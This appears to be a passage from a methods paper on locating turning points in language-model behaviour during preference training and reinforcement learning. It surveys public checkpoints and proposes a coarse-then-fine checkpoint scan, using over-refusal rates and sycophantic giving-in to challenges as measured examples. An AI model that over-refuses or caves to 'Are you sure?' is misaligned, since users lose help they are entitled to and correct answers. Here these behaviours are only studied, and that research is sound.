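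Developers usually release one checkpoint per training stage, which leaves out how the model changes during DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of ten models it uses from the OLMo, Tülu and Zephyr families. Each model has one checkpoint from just before DPO and one from just after it. Even OLMo 2 1B, which has five released checkpoints because it goes through two rounds of reinforcement learning, has none from within the DPO stage.

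If the DPO model scores higher than both the SFT model and the final model by more than noise, the score must have peaked somewhere between SFT and the end of training. The peak could have come during DPO, at the switch to reinforcement learning or partway through reinforcement learning. If the score rises from each stage to the next, it could still have peaked and fallen within any of them.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops Olmo, publishes scores on 17 benchmarks for each of three training stages. The DPO model, from the middle stage, scores highest on four benchmarks in Ai2's results for *Olmo 3 7B Think* and on three in its results for *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*. If the stages came in random order, the middle one would be highest on about six. Only HumanEval+ (coding) and PopQA peak at the DPO stage in both sizes. AIME 2024, a math competition, rises from 69.6 to 74.6 and then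 falls to 71.6 in the smaller model, but rises throughout in the larger one. The safety score rises at every stage in both. Reversals that recur across sizes are therefore better candidates for turning points, since a few will appear by chance in any long list of benchmarks.

Checkpoints cover pretraining much better than preference training. *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* offers 118 models from the three main phases of pretraining and 10 from the phases that extend the context length, but only one from each post-training step. The one from preference training is a "soup", an average of the weights of several models, so it isn't a point along any training run. Huang and Cai point out that parts of post-training can't be fully observed from the public checkpoints of two model families.

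In Huang and Cai's dense series of Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, the model's tendency to give in to an opposing opinion jumped within 2,000 steps after the pretraining data began to include instructions. Its tendency to give in to a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", was still about zero at that point (−0.03) and rose to 0.17 over the next 2,000 steps. Comparing only the models from before and after this phase could have shown that both tendencies changed, but not which changed first.

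Checkpoints from within preference training are harder to find:

- Ai2 has released step-by-step checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B Think, but that repository starts from the DPO model and covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Ai2's *olmo 3 post training* collection includes "RL Zero" models with intermediate checkpoints. They go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no preference stage.
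- The card for Olmo 3 32B Think DPO doesn't mention step checkpoints. Ai2 does mention them on the card for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct DPO, but the example there, step 1,375, is the same as on the card for the 7B reinforcement-learning model. The passage may be copied, and listing the repository's branches would settle whether the checkpoints exist.
- Nemotron-Cascade has a repository of intermediate checkpoints with a folder for RLHF, from which *Coopshift* takes one model.

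None of these is clearly a series of checkpoints from within DPO or RLHF, so for now a researcher who wants one will probably have to rerun the stage. This is possible when the data and settings are open, as they were for the OLMo 2 1B rerun in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. That rerun saved a checkpoint every 500 DPO updates. By the spacing formula, this interval is too wide for the 400-step peak, but it would understate the height of a peak about 1,600 steps wide by at most a tenth.

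A rerun should also end up close to the released model. For the 20 SFT checkpoints, this was checked by having language models judge answers from the rerun and the official model on two chat benchmarks. For a study of refusal or sycophancy, the two models should match on that behavior too.

### A coarse scan followed by a close one

Testing every checkpoint in every run is expensive, but saving checkpoints usually costs much less, so a developer can save many and test a few first.

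The first step is a coarse scan over the whole range. Suppose a developer trains for 1,000 steps and finds over-refusal rates of 10%, 10%, 18%, 14% and 10% at steps 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. If over-refusal rises once and then falls, it must peak between steps 250 and 750, the checkpoints on either side of the highest measured rate. The true peak could be 20% at step 600, for example, which is 100 steps later than the scan suggests. If noise could explain why another checkpoint's rate was lower than the highest one, the suspected range should also include that checkpoint's neighbors.

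When the rate at the last checkpoint is the highest, or within noise of the highest, the developer should extend training. A simple rule is to keep doubling the number of steps and scanning again until the rate is below its highest value by more than noise at two checkpoints in a row. Without a KL penalty, doubling the steps roughly doubles $d$ and quadruples the KL divergence. The developer should also set a maximum dose in advance, such as the largest that anyone would use in practice. If the rate is still at its highest there, the developer can conclude that the behavior does not peak up to that dose.

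*Olmo 3.1 7B Think* is one such extension, though of reinforcement learning rather than preference training. Its developers continued the final reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 7B Think for about 1,850 more steps, roughly one extra pass over the same data with the same recipe. They report that safety improved further, so Olmo 3 7B Think had not reached peak safety when it was released.

Continuing a finished run can differ from planning a longer one. If the learning rate had already fallen close to zero, the developer has to raise it again, which could itself make a behavior change direction. The optimizer also keeps running averages of past gradients, and restarting from the model's weights alone discards them. In the DPO stage of the OLMo 2 rerun, one of these averages covered roughly the last thousand updates. If a KL penalty has already stopped the model from moving further, extra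 steps will do little, and the developer needs to weaken the penalty instead. The safest approach is to start a new run with a longer schedule and look for both the rise and the fall within it.

The second step is to train fresh runs with new seeds and test closely spaced checkpoints around the suspected turning point. In the example, the developer would test every 50 steps from 250 to 750, plus the start and the end. This requires testing 13 checkpoints per run instead of 21 for the whole range, and the spacing would lower the measured height of a 10-point peak by at most 0.2 points. Much closer spacing is rarely worthwhile, because neighboring checkpoints near the peak are too similar to tell apart. Averaging them helps more. For a peak at step 600, the average of steps 550, 600 and 650 would be only 0.4 points lower and would use three times as many answers.

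The developer can use the fresh runs both to locate the turning point and to test it by leaving out one run at a time. For each run left out, the developer finds the highest three-checkpoint average in the mean of the other runs, then compares the same three checkpoints in the left-out run with that run's start and end. Chance variation in a run then doesn't affect where the developer looks for its peak. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the runs help choose each other's checkpoints, so a borderline result would still need new runs with the checkpoints fixed beforehand.

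If the fresh runs reach their turning points at very different steps, this method will understate the peak, for the same reason that averaging blurs it. The developer can then check whether the runs turn at similar values of $d$ and, if they do, choose the checkpoints by distance. If they don't, the behavior may still peak in every run, but no single stopping point will catch or avoid the peak in all of them.
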